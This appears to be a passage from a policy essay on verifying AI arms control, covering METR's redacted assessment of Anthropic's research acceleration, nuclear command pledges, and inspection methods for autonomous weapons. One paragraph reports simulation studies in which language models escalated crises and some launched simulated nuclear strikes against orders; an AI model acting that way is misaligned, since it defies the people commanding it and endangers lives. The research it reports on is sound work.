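Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's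 internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was an index combining many test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

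METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the explanation. But it found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including forecasts, estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) says Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for crediting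 AI with most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence.

Outside access still revealed something the public would otherwise have missed. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly but hadn't yet doubled the pace.

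According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

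Gyges (2026) had already rejected the whole arrangement in September, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and social ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. During the assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the threshold, which is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown. But Gyges is right about authority. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and other research, and METR had no power to insist on it.

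Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public from the acceleration study, but the terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models.

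A treaty would need more than this. A foreign government that saw only what the public sees would have METR's verdict without most of the evidence, so it would have to trust both METR and Anthropic. Inspectors from each side could see the evidence in a secure room, but each government would then be showing its rival how to speed up AI research.

METR's results also suggest that a limit on the speed of progress would be hard to enforce. If a treaty allowed no more than 1.5 times the old rate, inspectors couldn't tell from the published range of 1.1 to 2.9 whether Anthropic had complied. A rule about which models may help with research avoids that problem because inspectors can check it against usage records. But METR studied statistics and interviewed staff who weren't under a ban and had no violations to hide. Inspectors would need complete logs, and the people they interviewed might have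 reason to hide violations.

Companies might also have much to gain from cheating. Cotra reasons that if AI doubles the rate of progress without faster growth in computing, methods must improve two to three times as fast. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the current gain in labour at perhaps ten times, with great uncertainty. Companies could keep some of this gain under the nine-month rule by using older models, but one that secretly used its newest model could still gain a large lead over honest rivals.

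### Who controls nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) cites the pledge along with a 2023 US bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command and communications.

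The American and Chinese pledge implies that no AI system will decide on a nuclear launch, but it doesn't stop AI from analysing radar data, estimating whether an attack is under way or recommending a response. A president could read an AI-written summary, accept its advice in two minutes and still comply with the pledge.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to connect the armed forces' sensors and commanders, with AI organising incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the plan's priorities is to include nuclear command and communications. The paper also cites experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study, all five models escalated conflicts to some degree, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a later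 study of 12 models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. Simulations with older models are a poor guide to what a real system would advise, but they are a reason to care how much a leader relies on that advice.

Talks on autonomous weapons cover a wider range of machines, including drones that can select and attack targets by themselves. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text. Governments haven't decided whether the text will be binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

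### Why inspecting the weapon isn't enough

Nuclear inspectors have often been able to tell a permitted weapon from a forbidden one by measuring it. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked the same from outside, though a treaty banned only the SS-20. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

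No such measurement is possible on a drone. One setting might make it send a picture to an operator and wait for permission, while another lets it attack any vehicle that matches a description. The camera, processor and explosive are the same either way. Armies also have a legitimate reason to put capable processors on drones, which need to keep flying when an enemy jams their radio link. Banning the hardware would therefore ban many permitted weapons, but if it were allowed, an army could switch to the forbidden setting with a few keystrokes.

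The software can also change after the inspectors leave. They could record a hash of the approved program and compare it with the installed version on a later visit, but an army could load a different program between visits and restore the approved one before they returned. A chip that continuously reported which software was running would make this harder, but both sides would have to trust the chip, and it would have to keep reporting during a war, when its signals might help the enemy find the weapon.

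Even an accurate record of human approval may reveal little about who made the decision. If an officer approves 100 targets recommended by an AI program in an hour, she spends an average of 36 seconds on each. She may be checking them carefully against intelligence she already has, or she may be clicking "yes" because the program is usually right, and the record would show the same 100 approvals either way. Similarly, a writing log shows a person typing each sentence but not where she got the idea.

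Examining the program can't yet settle such questions. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for interpreting a model's internal workings don't produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Even if they did, that evidence would explain the machine's recommendation, not why the officer accepted it.

### Logs, demonstrations and procedures

A tamper-evident log could at least stop an army from inventing human approvals later. Each entry would record what the program recommended, what the officer saw and when she approved it. It would also include a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old record would break the chain from that point on. The army could give the latest hash to an international body every day. The body would learn nothing about operations, but it could check the log if somebody later alleged an unlawful attack. Scher suggests a comparable signed ledger for AI companies'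 code.

A log covers only the systems connected to it, so an army could keep some drones outside the scheme, or an officer could consult another program on a separate screen. A government accused of a war crime might also refuse to open the log, though refusing would be informative.

In a demonstration, an army would show inspectors that a weapon doesn't fire without an operator's permission. This could catch an unsafe design or clear up a misunderstanding about what a new weapon does. It proves little about wartime use because the army chooses the weapon, the software and the day. Inspectors could improve the test by picking a weapon at random from a depot, but they would still see only the software installed at that moment.

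Inspecting procedures seems more useful for judging whether human approval is a real check. Inspectors could read the manuals, interview officers and watch exercises in which some of the program's recommendations are deliberately wrong. If officers approved 45 of 50 wrong targets, their review would add very little. An army could train its officers to do well in such tests, but that would also make them better at catching real mistakes.

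Inspectors could also do a kind of mass balance, comparing the number of targets attacked with the time officers had to review them. Five officers working eight-hour shifts have 2,400 minutes a day between them. If the rules required at least 20 minutes of human review for each target, they could approve no more than 120 a day. An army that attacked 1,000 targets in a day with those five officers must have broken the rule, whatever its log showed. This check needs honest staff numbers and a reasonably accurate count of attacks, so it would suit an investigation after a war better than routine monitoring. It would be of little use for nuclear weapons, since there may be only one decision to check.

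Governments may refuse all of this. They regard nuclear command systems as among their deepest secrets, and a rival who learned how one worked might find a way to disable it. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control. Meanwhile, they favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. For example, governments could tell each other about their research on military AI.

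### What an unverified promise is worth

If nobody can detect violations of a promise, finding none is no evidence that the parties have kept it. Setting the detection rate to zero in the formula for a passed test leaves the chance of a violation unchanged. A promise can still be worth making if it lowers that chance. If ten governments each had a 40% chance of handing a certain decision to AI, and a treaty reduced this to 30%, one fewer government would do so on average, even without inspections.

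A promise could have this effect through the people who carry out orders. An engineer told to remove the human approval step can object more easily if her president has publicly promised to keep it. Scher suggests that leaders declare secret AI projects a serious offence even when a superior orders them. The precedent is a 1973 directive from the head of the CIA telling all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal role.

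Governments can also turn a promise into domestic law. A law like the 2023 nuclear bill would give officials a legal reason to refuse an order, and give legislators and courts something to enforce. For AI research, Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut worldwide effort on forbidden work to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. It also depends on people believing that governments will enforce the law. Even so, most companies would plausibly stop, since they need investors, staff and customers who don't want to break the law.

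Promises can also be useful signals. When Biden and Xi made theirs, each told the other's military that he regarded AI control of nuclear weapons as dangerous. That gave diplomats a shared starting point for more detailed talks. But it doesn't prove much about either leader's intentions, because a government that planned to cheat could have made the same statement just as easily.

The case against unverified promises is strongest where governments can gain by cheating. Arms control generally relies on reciprocity, as Brundage and colleagues note, and reciprocity works poorly when neither side can see what the other is doing. An honest government may unknowingly fall behind one that cheats, or two honest governments may come to suspect each other and abandon a treaty that both have kept.

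Brundage and colleagues count the bans on blinding lasers and biological weapons among the successes of arms control. Neither ban has an inspection system. The laser ban has held up well, perhaps partly because the weapons had limited military value and doctors could recognise the injuries. But the Soviet Union joined the biological weapons ban and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Autonomous weapons seem closer to biological weapons than to blinding lasers, because they could be very useful and their victims' injuries wouldn't show whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

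The nuclear pledge is easier to defend than an unverified ban on AI research. Most leaders presumably want to keep control of their own nuclear weapons, so they give up little by making the pledge and have little reason to break it. But a government might see an automatic system as protection if it fears that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they respond. Under a ban on AI research, every company and government that obeys gives up a possible advantage, and each has reason to suspect that the others don't obey.

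A government with the right to inspect may not use it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other government has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no government has ever used this power. Yet the convention's own investigators concluded that Syria, a member since 2013, had used chemical weapons several times after joining. The power may have deterred some violations, but governments also have reasons not to use it, since an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and the accused may demand one in return.

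This problem would probably be worse for AI, since inspectors at a laboratory or command centre might find only ordinary computers running permitted software. A treaty could reduce the embarrassment by choosing some sites at random each year, so that no government had to accuse another. Random visits would give inspectors regular chances to read the logs, question the staff and meet people who might want to talk, though they wouldn't reveal an officer's reasons for trusting a program.
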